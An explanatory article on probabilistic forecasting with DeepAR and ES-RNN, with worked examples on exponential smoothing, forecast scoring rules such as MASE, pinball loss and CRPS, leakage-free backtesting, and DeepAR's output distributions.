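# DeepAR and the exponential-smoothing–RNN hybrid: probabilistic forecasting with recurrent networks trained on many time series

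## Background on probabilistic forecasts, exponential smoothing and recurrent networks

DeepAR and ES-RNN are two methods for forecasting time series with recurrent neural networks. A time series is a sequence of values measured at regular times, such as the weekly sales of one item in a shop. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) at Amazon described DeepAR, a network that learns from many series at once and outputs a probability distribution for the next value of each. A year later Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won the M4 forecasting competition with ES-RNN, which combines a recurrent network with exponential smoothing, a family of simple methods that dates from the 1940s and 1950s. Both methods forecast several steps ahead and can estimate how uncertain their forecasts are.

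### Why one number is not enough

A retailer that sells several thousand items might need to decide today how many units of each to stock for the next eight weeks. The number of future time steps to forecast, here eight, is called the horizon. For two of the items, a kitchen sponge and a garden lamp, the best single guess of total sales over this period might be 40 units each, even though sponge sales hardly vary and lamp sales swing with the weather. A forecast of just 40 units for each gives the retailer no reason to treat them differently.

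The best order depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If every unit short loses 9 dollars of profit and every unsold unit wastes 3 dollars, one more unit is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling, times 9, exceeds its chance of going unsold, times 3. The retailer should therefore add units until the probability that the stock covers demand reaches 9/(9+3), or 0.75. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. If demand for each item follows a bell curve around 40, with a standard deviation of 5 units for the sponge and 20 for the lamp, the retailer should stock about 43 sponges and 53 lamps. If the two costs were swapped, the answers would be about 37 and 27. Calculating these quantities requires the spread of demand as well as the point forecast of 40.

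The retailer needs a probabilistic forecast, which gives a distribution over future values. A quantile is the value below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability, so 43 and 53 are the 0.75 quantiles of the two distributions. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For example, the range from the 0.025 to the 0.975 quantile is a 95% interval. A point forecast is usually the mean or median of the same distribution (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020, *Forecasting in social settings*).

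Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside a forecast interval, or below a quantile, and calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Classical methods have a poor record of calibration. Makridakis and colleagues applied automatic versions of exponential smoothing and ARIMA (a family of models that predict a series from its own past values and past errors) to data from two early forecasting competitions. Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals was as low as 76.8% in places and never above 95%. They attribute this to the standard formulas, which treat the chosen model as correct, rarely allow for error in the estimated parameters, and mostly assume bell-shaped errors when real errors often have fatter tails. A retailer who relied on such intervals would run out of stock more often than planned.

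### One model per series, or one model for all

A retailer can forecast several thousand items with either local models or a global model. A local model is fitted to one series, so the retailer would need several thousand of them, each with its own parameters. A global model is one model fitted to many series together. It still forecasts each item from that item's own history, but it applies the same fitted rule to every item.

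Classical forecasting was local, meaning that each series got its own model. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, describe this as the safest choice because it makes the fewest assumptions, allowing for the possibility that each series comes from a different process. Local methods were also practical with the equipment of the time. When Robert Brown set out to forecast demand for thousands of items in US Navy warehouses after the Second World War, a method with one or two parameters per item was simple enough for mechanical calculators.

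The local approach has little data to fit each model. Three years of weekly sales give 156 values and only three Christmases. A model with more than a handful of parameters will overfit, meaning it will fit random variation in those three years as well as the underlying pattern. To prevent this, a forecaster has to choose the seasonal pattern, relevant holidays and outside variables by hand, which nobody can do carefully for thousands of items. For an item that went on sale last week, there is almost no data to fit.

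A global model pools data across series, so 5,000 items with 156 weeks each give it 780,000 values to learn from. This allows a far more complex model without overfitting. Salinas and colleagues argue that pooling also reduces manual work and makes it possible to forecast items with little or no history by drawing on similar ones. However, one function has to serve every series, including those that behave quite differently from the rest.

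A global model shares parameters across series, but once trained it usually forecasts each one independently. It is easy to confuse with a multivariate model, in which, for example, the sales of one item help predict the sales of another. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that a global model does not imply any such dependence between series.

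### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing is the classical local method that matters most for ES-RNN. It estimates a few features of a series and updates those estimates with each new value, using a weighted average that favours recent data. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces the method to 1944, when Brown, an analyst for the US Navy, devised a way to track submarines from a stream of position readings. In the early 1950s Brown adapted the idea to data recorded at intervals, and the Navy adopted it to forecast demand for spare parts, partly because it required storing less data than a moving average.

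Simple exponential smoothing tracks one feature, the level, which is roughly the current typical value of the series. Write $y_t$ for the observed value at time $t$ and $\ell_t$ for the level. Then

$$\ell_t = \alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1},$$

where the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The same formula, rearranged, moves the old level by a fraction $\alpha$ of the last forecast error. If the level was 100, this week's sales are 120 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the new level is 106. Unrolled over time, the level is an average of all past values whose weights shrink geometrically: 0.3 for this week, 0.21 for last week, 0.147 for the week before. The forecast is simply the latest level, so it is flat, with 106 for each of the next eight weeks.

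A flat forecast is a poor one for an item whose sales are growing. Charles Holt, working independently of Brown in the 1950s, added a second running estimate, the trend $b_t$, which is the typical change in level from one step to the next. A second smoothing parameter $\beta$ governs its update, $b_t = \beta(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}$, and the level update now starts from $\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}$ in place of $\ell_{t-1}$. The forecast for $k$ steps ahead is a straight line:

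$$\hat{y}_{t+k} = \ell_t + k\, b_t.$$

With a level of 106 and a trend of 2 units a week, the forecast for week eight is 122. Straight-line forecasts tend to overshoot at long horizons, so a common variant, the damped trend, multiplies the trend by a further factor below 1 at each step. With a factor of 0.9, the week-eight forecast drops to about 116. In 2005, after half a century of research into alternatives, Gardner judged that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series.

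The third feature is the season. In the Holt-Winters method, which takes its name from Holt and from Peter Winters, who tested Holt's methods on real data in 1960, every position in the seasonal cycle has its own index. For weekly data with a yearly pattern that means 52 indices. An index of 1.25 marks a week in which sales typically run 25% above the level. In the multiplicative version the forecast is

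$$\hat{y}_{t+k} = (\ell_t + k\, b_t)\; s_{t+k-m},$$

where $m$ is the length of the cycle, $k$ is at most $m$, and $s_{t+k-m}$ is the most recent index for the same position in the cycle. If week eight has an index of 1.25, the forecast of 122 becomes 152.5. To update an index, the method divides the new observation by the current level and averages the result with the old index; to update the level, it first divides the observation by the index, so that a Christmas peak does not pass for growth. An additive version, which adds the seasonal effect instead of multiplying by it, suits series whose seasonal swings stay the same size as the level changes.

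These formulas produce point forecasts. Prediction intervals need a statistical basis, and for a long time critics regarded exponential smoothing as an ad hoc procedure without one. Later work provided that basis by pairing each method with a state-space model, which describes how hidden quantities such as the level evolve under random shocks. Gardner notes that two such models, one with additive errors and one with multiplicative errors, can give the same point forecasts but different variances, and therefore different prediction intervals.

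Two limitations remain. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) observe in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that Holt's trend is a straight line largely because straight lines are convenient to fit. Each series is also fitted separately, so information from one cannot improve the forecast of another.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM cell

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training adjusts these weights to reduce the error on known examples. The simplest kind, the feed-forward network, takes a fixed-length window of past values and returns a forecast. It carries no information from one window to the next.

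A recurrent network does carry something over. At each time step it holds a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, and computes the new state from the old one and the new input $x_t$, which might contain last week's sales, the price and the week of the year:

$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b).$$

Here $W$ and $V$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a further set of weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights are the same at every step. After the network has processed two years of an item's sales, the hidden state is a compressed summary of them, and a final layer turns it into a forecast. In a global recurrent network, as Hewamalage and colleagues describe it, all the series share the same weights, but each has its own state.

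The level in exponential smoothing is also a state carried through time, but the forecaster defines its meaning in advance. In a recurrent network, training determines what the entries of the hidden state represent, and they are rarely easy to interpret.

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training works backwards through the time steps to find how much each weight contributed to an error, and over many steps this signal tends either to fade to nothing or to grow out of control. When it fades, the network cannot learn that sales this December depend on sales last December. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory cell, or LSTM, in 1997 to get around this. It has a second state, the cell state $C_t$, which serves as the long-term memory:

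$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The cell computes a candidate for new content, $\tilde{C}_t$, and three gates, $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, from the current input and the previous hidden state. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result passes into the hidden state. After eight steps, an entry keeps about 66% of its original content if its forget gate stays at 0.95, but less than half a percent if the gate stays at 0.5.

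With the forget gate fixed at $1-\alpha$ and the input gate at $\alpha$, the first of the two equations becomes simple exponential smoothing of the candidate values. An LSTM can vary those proportions from week to week according to the data, but to do so it needs far more weights than 156 observations can determine.

### From the early competitions to DeepAR and ES-RNN

Forecasters have tried to test whether such flexibility improves forecasts by holding competitions. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 series and found that simple ones did better than the more sophisticated ARIMA models. Several statisticians at the Royal Statistical Society blamed the pair's lack of skill. Makridakis responded with an open competition on 1,001 series, published in 1982, which largely confirmed the result. According to Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting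 competitions*, it also showed that averages of several methods tend to beat their component methods. The M3 competition followed in 1998 with 3,003 series. One of its two best performers, the Theta method, is equivalent to an average of a linear regression and a form of simple exponential smoothing, although it looked complicated at first.

Neural networks did badly in these contests. M3 had only one neural entry, which did relatively poorly. Sven Crone organised the NN3 competition in 2006 to attract more, and *Advances in forecasting with neural networks* (Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos, 2011) reported the results. Over 60 algorithms competed on 111 monthly series from M3, and none outperformed the original M3 contestants. Makridakis and colleagues summarise a later comparison on 1,045 of the monthly M3 series, in which the most accurate machine learning method was less accurate than the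 worst statistical one.

The competitions provide strong evidence against local networks, each trained on a single series, when the series are short. They provide much less evidence about global networks, which are trained on many series. Forecasters at the time typically fitted a separate network to each series, and the longest series in NN3 had 126 observations, which Hyndman considers too few to fit a good neural network. An early sign that global networks might do better came when Smyl won a smaller contest, CIF 2016, with two global LSTM models, one for each forecast horizon.

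DeepAR appeared the next year and reportedly improved accuracy by around 15% over the best existing methods on several real data sets. Amazon's setting suited a global model unusually well because a large retailer has sales histories for many related products. The series in the M4 competition were much more mixed. ES-RNN won it in 2018, while most pure machine learning entries did worse than simple benchmarks. Smyl and colleagues explain that networks trained across many series tended to average their responses too much, so Smyl gave each series its own smoothing parameters and used a shared network for the rest. More recent work extends this sharing with pretrained forecasting models, also called time-series foundation models, each of which is trained once on a large mixed collection of series and then forecasts new ones without retraining.

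## Choosing how the forecasts will be scored

A retailer deciding between exponential smoothing, DeepAR and ES-RNN should choose the measure of error before building any of them. A different forecast scores best under each measure, so the choice determines what the models should be built to predict.

Suppose a spare part sells nothing in six weeks out of ten and 5 units in each of the other four, in no pattern. Its mean weekly sales are 2, its median is 0 and its 0.9 quantile is 5. Forecasting 0 every week gives an average absolute error of 2, while forecasting 2 gives 2.4. The forecast of 2 is better on squared error, with an average of 6 against 10 for the forecast of 0. In general, the median minimises absolute error, the mean minimises squared error, and a chosen quantile minimises pinball loss, which is defined below. A retailer who asks for the "best" forecast without naming a measure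 could therefore reasonably receive 0, 2 or 5.

A mismatch between the quantity forecast and the scoring measure can make an ignorant forecaster look better than an expert. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value. One forecaster knew the process that generated the data and forecast the true mean each day. Another predicted 0.05 every day. The expert had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). When the expert forecast the median instead, its absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever commissions a forecast must either disclose the measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a quantile.

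Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, criticise papers that compare methods on absolute error after training only their own method to minimise it. They also cite Kolassa's view that each measure needs its own forecast. But they report that Koutsandreas and colleagues found little loss of accuracy from training on one measure and evaluating on another, and that the best methods were mostly the same across measures when the sample was large. These findings are somewhat reassuring for large collections of ordinary series, but less so for the spare part, whose mean and median demand are far apart.

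### Point forecasts: sMAPE, MASE and OWA

An average error of 10 units is small for an item that sells 1,000 a week and large for one that sells 12. To average over series of different sizes, a measure has to remove the scale, and the M4 competition used two ways of doing so. Write $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the history of a series, $h$ for the horizon and $\hat y_{n+k}$ for the forecast $k$ steps ahead. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error is

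$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{|y_{n+k}-\hat y_{n+k}|}{|y_{n+k}|+|\hat y_{n+k}|}.$$

The M4 competition's version of symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) runs from 0 to 200%. Nixtla, which publishes forecasting software, leaves out a factor of 2, so its version runs from 0 to 100% and gives half the M4 figure for the same forecasts.

Despite its name, sMAPE is not symmetric. If sales are 100, a forecast of 80 scores 22.2% and a forecast of 120 scores 18.2%, so models that forecast slightly too high have an advantage. sMAPE is also unreliable when sales are near zero. In a week with no sales, forecasts of 0.1 units and 1,000 units both score 200%, and a correct forecast of 0 gives zero divided by zero.

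The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, divides by the typical past change in the series instead:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{D}\cdot\frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}|y_{n+k}-\hat y_{n+k}|, \qquad D=\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|.$$

Here $m$ is the length of the seasonal cycle, so $D$ is the average error of a naive forecast that repeats the value from one cycle earlier. M4 set $m$ to 12 for monthly, 4 for quarterly and 24 for hourly data, and to 1 for everything else, according to *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020). If an item's sales have changed by an average of 10 units from week to week and the forecasts miss by an average of 15, MASE is 1.5.

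Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE because the alternatives failed on ordinary data. They tested the common measures on three series, including monthly sales of a lubricant and Disney stock returns, and only MASE avoided infinite or undefined values on all three. MASE is still undefined for a series whose history never changes, and a nearly flat history makes $D$ so small that the series can dominate the average.

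A model with a MASE above 1 can still beat the naive forecast. With $m=1$, $D$ measures errors one step ahead, whereas the model might be forecasting eight weeks ahead, which is harder. For the same reason, MASE values for different horizons are not comparable. Values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same divisor. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula whose divisor includes the test period as well as the history, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) computes the divisor from the test period alone. M4's divisor is known when the forecast is made, so it only rescales the errors. A divisor that depends on future values can also change which forecast is best for a series.

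M4 ranked point forecasts by combining the two measures into an overall weighted average:

$$\text{OWA}=\frac12\left[\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right].$$

Naive2 repeats the last value after adjusting for seasonality, and its own OWA is 1 by definition. A method with an sMAPE of 12% against 15% for Naive2, and a MASE of 1.8 against 2.0, has ratios of 0.8 and 0.9, which average to an OWA of 0.85. The result depends heavily on the mix of series. Monthly, quarterly and yearly series made up 95,000 of M4's 100,000, and only 414 were hourly, so a method could do badly on hourly data with almost no effect on its overall score. OWA also doesn't measure how well a method estimates uncertainty.

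### Quantiles and whole distributions

The retailer in the newsvendor problem needs a quantile. For a forecast $\hat y$ of the quantile at level $q$, the pinball loss is

$$L_q(y,\hat y)=\begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y\ge \hat y,\\ (1-q)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y<\hat y.\end{cases}$$

If the forecast for the 0.9 quantile is 50 units and demand turns out to be 60, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If demand is 40, the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The newsvendor's costs of 9 dollars for each unit short and 3 for each unit left over are 12 times the pinball loss at 0.75. The reasoning that led the retailer to the 0.75 quantile therefore applies at any level, and a forecaster minimises the average loss at 0.9 by forecasting the 0.9 quantile.

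Extreme quantiles need a lot of data to test. A 0.975 quantile should lie above 39 outcomes in 40, so an eight-week test of a single item provides almost no evidence of whether the quantile is accurate.

Salinas and colleagues evaluated DeepAR with a version of pinball loss that they call $\rho$-risk. For each item $i$ they add up sales over a span of weeks to get a total $Z_i$, forecast the $\rho$-quantile $\hat Z_i$ of that total, and compute

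$$\rho\text{-risk}=\frac{2\sum_i L_\rho(Z_i,\hat Z_i)}{\sum_i Z_i}.$$

If two items sell 60 and 40 units and the 0.9-quantile forecast for each is 50, the losses of 9 and 1 give a 0.9-risk of 2 × 10/100, or 0.2. At $\rho=0.5$, the measure is total absolute error divided by total sales. The formula in the DeepAR paper has the two weights swapped, with $\rho$ on forecasts that are too high, so code that copies it would favor forecasts of the 0.1 quantile when computing the 0.9-risk.

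Because $\rho$-risk divides by the total for all items, the biggest sellers dominate it. An item that sells 10,000 units can affect the score as much as a thousand items that sell 10 each. A retailer might want this weighting, but it makes the score a poor measure of forecasts for slow sellers, which are the majority of items in Amazon's data.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, evaluates the whole distribution. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, then

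$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx = 2\int_0^1 L_q\big(y,F^{-1}(q)\big)\,dq,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $F^{-1}(q)$ is the forecast quantile at level $q$. The right-hand side is twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles. A third form, $E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$, with $X$ and $X'$ drawn independently from the forecast, is convenient for models that forecast by simulation. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to sales of 30 and 50, and sales are 50. The first term is 10 and the second is 5, so the CRPS is 5. A point forecast of 40 would score 10, because for a single number the CRPS is just the absolute error.

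The CRPS is in the units of the data, so forecasters need to scale it before averaging it over different items. It also gives the tails little weight, so a model can score well overall with a poor 0.99 quantile. When computed separately for each week, it does not measure whether a model captures the dependence between weeks, which matters for forecasting total sales over eight weeks. Many studies approximate the CRPS with weighted quantile loss, which uses a handful of quantiles.

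### Prediction intervals

M4 also invited 95% prediction intervals. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$\text{IS}=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\}.$$

The first term is the interval's width, and the others add a penalty proportional to how far the outcome falls outside the interval. Hyndman (2017), in *M4 Forecasting Competition update*, notes that $\alpha$ is 0.05 for M4's intervals, so each unit outside the interval adds 40 to the score. If the interval is 80 to 120 and the outcome is 125, the score is 40 + 40 × 5 = 240. An interval of 70 to 130 would have scored 60. If the outcome had been 100, the narrower interval would have had the better score, 40 compared with 60.

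For a 95% interval, the interval score is 40 times the sum of the pinball losses at the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, so the interval between those two quantiles has the best expected score.

The mean scaled interval score, MSIS, averages the interval score over the horizon and divides by the same $D$ as MASE:

$$\text{MSIS}=\frac{1}{D}\cdot\frac1h\sum_{k=1}^{h}\text{IS}_{n+k}.$$

With a $D$ of 8, the scores of 240 and 60 become 30 and 7.5. The penalty is heavy enough that a few large misses can decide a comparison. A reader also cannot tell from a single MSIS figure whether a method lost because its intervals were too wide or missed too often.

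### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim of probabilistic forecasting as making distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Sharpness means narrowness and depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. A forecaster could be calibrated over the year by issuing the same distribution every week, based on all past weeks, but that distribution would be far too wide for most weeks and of no use in planning for Christmas.

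Pinball loss, the CRPS and the interval score each combine calibration and sharpness in one number. All three are proper, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. In practice, every model is wrong to some degree, and a sharp model can beat a better-calibrated one. For example, 95% intervals of width 40 that miss 10% of the time, by 2 units on average, have a mean interval score of 40 + 40 × 0.1 × 2, or 48. Intervals of width 60 that miss exactly 5% of the time, by 1 unit on average, score 62, which is worse even though their coverage is correct.

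A simulation in Modern Forecasting's *How confident are you?* shows how far coverage and interval score can diverge. The simulation fitted three versions of exponential smoothing to 1,000 artificial monthly series with seasonality but no trend, then tested their 95% intervals on the next 24 months. The table gives width and interval score relative to the correctly specified model.

| Model | Coverage | Width | Interval score |
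|---|---|---|---|
| Season left out | 95.8% | 2.25 | 2.09 |
| Unnecessary trend added | 91.0% | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Correct form | 93.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The non-seasonal model had coverage closest to 95%, but only because its intervals were more than twice as wide as necessary. The model with the best score had coverage slightly below 95%.

The same confusion affects research on newer models. Adler and colleagues found that weighted quantile loss made ARIMA look like the best-calibrated model on blood glucose data, but a direct comparison of stated and observed frequencies contradicted this. Forecasters who want to know about calibration therefore have to measure it separately. The M4 organisers ranked intervals by MSIS but also published how far each method's coverage was from 95%, as the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page explains.

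### Testing on past data without leakage

Forecasters can estimate any of these scores in advance by running a backtest. They pick a past date as the cutoff, forecast from the data available then, and compare the result with what happened. Rolling-origin backtesting repeats this at several cutoffs. With 156 weeks of sales and an eight-week horizon, the retailer could forecast from the end of weeks 116, 124, 132, 140 and 148, which gives five tests covering the last 40 weeks.

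M4 used one cutoff per series and withheld the later values, which guards well against cheating. For a single retailer, one cutoff is risky, because a test that covers only November and December is weak evidence of accuracy in spring. Random cross-validation, the usual alternative in machine learning, hides scattered observations and predicts them from the rest. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that it does not suit recurrent networks, because the network's state has to pass through the series in order.

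A backtest is informative only if the model uses nothing that was unknown at the cutoff. Breaking this rule is called leakage, and it is easy to do. A forecaster might divide each series by its average over all 156 weeks before splitting the data, or give the model the actual temperature in a week it is supposed to forecast. The model can use planned prices and promotions if the retailer had set them by the cutoff.

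Global models add another way for test information to leak into training, since one series can reveal the future of another. If a recession falls in the training period of some series and the test period of others, the model can learn its effects before being tested on it. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this can easily happen with M4, whose series cover different dates. Pretrained models may even have been trained on the test data itself. Adler and colleagues evaluated five of them on six test sets. One test set was the retail data from M5, the competition after M4, and two of the models had already been trained on it.

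For the same reason, the retailer cannot train DeepAR once on all 156 weeks and then backtest it from week 116. The shared weights would already reflect the later sales of every item. The retailer can instead retrain at each cutoff on earlier data only, which here means five training runs, or train once on the first 116 weeks and freeze the weights. A frozen network still updates its state with each item's new sales at later cutoffs, but its weights don't change. Salinas and colleagues froze the weights in their tests on electricity and traffic data. Freezing takes less computation, but the weights become more out of date with each cutoff, while exponential smoothing software normally refits every time. Anyone comparing the two methods should report which procedure each one followed.

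Tuning needs its own data as well. If the retailer tries 50 network sizes and keeps the one with the best backtest score, that score overstates the network's accuracy. Salinas and colleagues chose their settings on a held-out tenth of the training windows, without using the test period. They acknowledge that these windows overlapped in time with the others and that separate periods would have been better. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) proposes standards for forecasts aimed at smallholder farmers. Developers would disclose any model selection or fine-tuning on test data and compare their forecasts with simple baselines and leading open-source models. For sales, the simplest baselines are last week's value and the value from the same week last year.

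Finally, the retailer should choose which items to examine before seeing how they sold. If it checks the forecasts for last season's best sellers, even a perfectly calibrated model will seem to have forecast too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that the selection creates this bias, because items become best sellers partly through good luck. Grouping items by their forecasts instead of their sales avoids the problem.

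## Building and training DeepAR

DeepAR breaks an eight-week forecast into eight one-week forecasts. Write $y_{i,t}$ for the sales of item $i$ in week $t$, $n$ for the last observed week and $x_i$ for other known facts about the item and the calendar. The probability of any particular future is the probability of its first week, times the probability of its second week given the first, and so on:

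$$p(y_{i,n+1},\dots,y_{i,n+8})=\prod_{k=1}^{8}p\big(y_{i,n+k}\mid y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,n+k-1},\,x_i\big).$$

A single recurrent network computes every factor in this product for every item, so the only aim of training is to make the network predict the distribution of the next value well.

### Inputs

For each week, the network receives the previous week's sales and the covariates $x_{i,t}$. In their tests, Salinas and colleagues always included the item's age, the number of time steps since its first observation. They added the week of the year for weekly data, the month for monthly data, and the hour and day of the week for hourly data. They standardised all covariates to mean 0 and variance 1.

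A retailer can add prices or promotions as covariates if it knows their values for the whole forecast horizon. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers DeepAR in its SageMaker machine learning service, and AWS's *How the DeepAR Algorithm Works* suggests using these covariates for "what if" forecasts, such as the effect of a price change. These forecasts can mislead if the retailer has mostly cut prices when demand was weak, because the network will learn that low prices go with low sales.

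Another input identifies the kind of item. A category such as clothing has no natural numerical value, so the network gives each category an embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts along with the other weights. Categories with similar sales patterns can end up with similar lists. Salinas and colleagues used coarse product categories for Amazon's retail data. For the smaller public data sets, they gave every series its own embedding, which lets the model learn patterns specific to each series, but a series added later has no embedding.

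The original model received only the latest value at each step, so with weekly data the LSTM's state had to carry any information about last Christmas for 52 steps. SageMaker's version also receives lagged values. For daily data, according to AWS's *DeepAR Hyperparameters*, these are the values from one, two, three and four weeks earlier and from a year earlier.

### The recursion and the training objective

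The network updates its hidden state from the old state and the new inputs:

$$h_{i,t}=\text{LSTM}\big(h_{i,t-1},\;y_{i,t-1}/\nu_i,\;x_{i,t}\big).$$

The factor $\nu_i$ measures the typical size of item $i$'s sales and brings large and small items into a similar range. Salinas and colleagues used three LSTM layers throughout, each taking the hidden state of the layer below as input, with 120 cells per layer for the Amazon data. Training a network of this size, with roughly 300,000 weights, is feasible only because it learns from all the items together.

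An output layer then converts the top hidden state into the parameters of a probability distribution. For a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, these are the mean and the standard deviation:

$$\mu=w_\mu^{\top}h_{i,t}+b_\mu,\qquad \sigma=\log\!\big(1+\exp(w_\sigma^{\top}h_{i,t}+b_\sigma)\big).$$

The softplus function, $\log(1+e^{x})$, turns any number into a positive one. It is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. Without it, the network could output a negative standard deviation.

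Training adjusts all the weights to maximise the log-likelihood, which is the log of the probability (or probability density) that the model gave to what happened, summed over items and weeks:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\sum_t\log p\big(y_{i,t}\mid\theta_{i,t}\big),$$

where $\theta_{i,t}$ stands for the distribution's parameters. Suppose the model forecasts a mean of 120 units. If sales turn out to be 125, a standard deviation of 10 gives a log-likelihood of −3.35, which is better than the −4.30 from a standard deviation of 29. If sales are 150, the narrow distribution scores −7.72 and the wide one −4.82. Over many weeks, training pushes the standard deviation towards the typical size of the errors in similar circumstances. Log-likelihood is a proper score, like pinball loss, but it is not the measure on which Salinas and colleagues evaluated the model.

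All the past values are known during training, so the computer can calculate every term directly and improve the weights by gradient descent. State-space models, by contrast, contain hidden random quantities that the forecaster has to estimate first. When DeepAR forecasts, each forecast after the first week depends on sales that have not happened yet, so the model draws a possible value for each week and uses it as the next input.

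### Choosing the output distribution

The forecaster chooses the family of distributions, and the network outputs its parameters. Salinas and colleagues used the Gaussian for real-valued data such as electricity consumption. The Gaussian suits quantities that vary symmetrically and stay well away from zero. For an item with mean sales of 1.5 units a week and a standard deviation of 1.6, it puts about 17% of its probability on negative sales.

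For counts, they used the negative binomial distribution:

$$p(y\mid\mu,\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(y+\frac1\alpha)}{\Gamma(y+1)\,\Gamma(\frac1\alpha)}\left(\frac{1}{1+\alpha\mu}\right)^{1/\alpha}\left(\frac{\alpha\mu}{1+\alpha\mu}\right)^{y},\qquad \text{Var}(y)=\mu+\alpha\mu^2.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and the network produces both $\mu$ and $\alpha$ through a softplus. The distribution covers only whole numbers from zero up. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the distribution approaches the Poisson, whose variance equals its mean. Sales usually vary more than that, and a larger $\alpha$ adds the extra variance. The distribution can be written in other ways, but in preliminary experiments training converged especially fast with this one.

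The negative binomial has a single peak, so it fits some slow-selling items poorly. The spare part that sells nothing in six weeks out of ten and 5 units in the other four has mean sales of 2 and a variance of 6. A negative binomial with the same mean and variance has an $\alpha$ of 1 and gives zero sales a probability of 33% instead of the true 60%. Its 0.9 quantile is correct, at 5 units, but its 0.975 quantile is 9, although the part never sells more than 5.

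Distributions that account for zeros separately fit such items better. A zero-inflated negative binomial mixes extra zeros into an ordinary negative binomial. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) cites recent work that pairs it with deep networks to model event records. A hurdle-shifted negative binomial uses one probability for whether anything sells and a negative binomial, shifted up by one, for how much sells. It could match the spare part's 60% exactly.

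A third option is the Tweedie distribution, which combines a spike at zero with a continuous, long-tailed curve over positive values. Its variance is $\phi\mu^{r}$, where $\phi$ is a dispersion parameter and $r$ lies between 1 and 2. Because the curve is continuous, the model can forecast fractional sales, such as 2.7 units, which the retailer then has to round.

*Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) compared the negative binomial, hurdle-shifted and Tweedie outputs on more than 40,000 series with many zeros, using DeepAR and several other global models. The Tweedie gave the best estimates of the highest quantiles, but the three differed little at lower quantiles. *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025) also found that the Tweedie estimated the highest quantiles accurately, using models fitted to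 one series at a time. Switching to the Tweedie might therefore help a retailer that has to meet 99% of demand for spare parts, but a retailer that stocks to the 0.75 quantile would gain little.

AWS recommends the Student-t distribution for real-valued data with occasional large jumps. It looks like a Gaussian but has fatter tails, so one extreme week inflates the estimated spread for ordinary weeks less. It can also produce negative and fractional values, which makes it a questionable choice for slow-selling products. For quantities between 0 and 1, such as the share of time that cars occupy a stretch of road, AWS offers the beta distribution.

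### Training windows, new items and missing values

For training, the software cuts each item's 156 weeks into windows of fixed length, each made up of a conditioning range and the prediction range that follows it. With a 16-week conditioning range and an 8-week prediction range, each item provides 133 windows, and 5,000 items provide 665,000. These windows overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 665,000 independent examples would.

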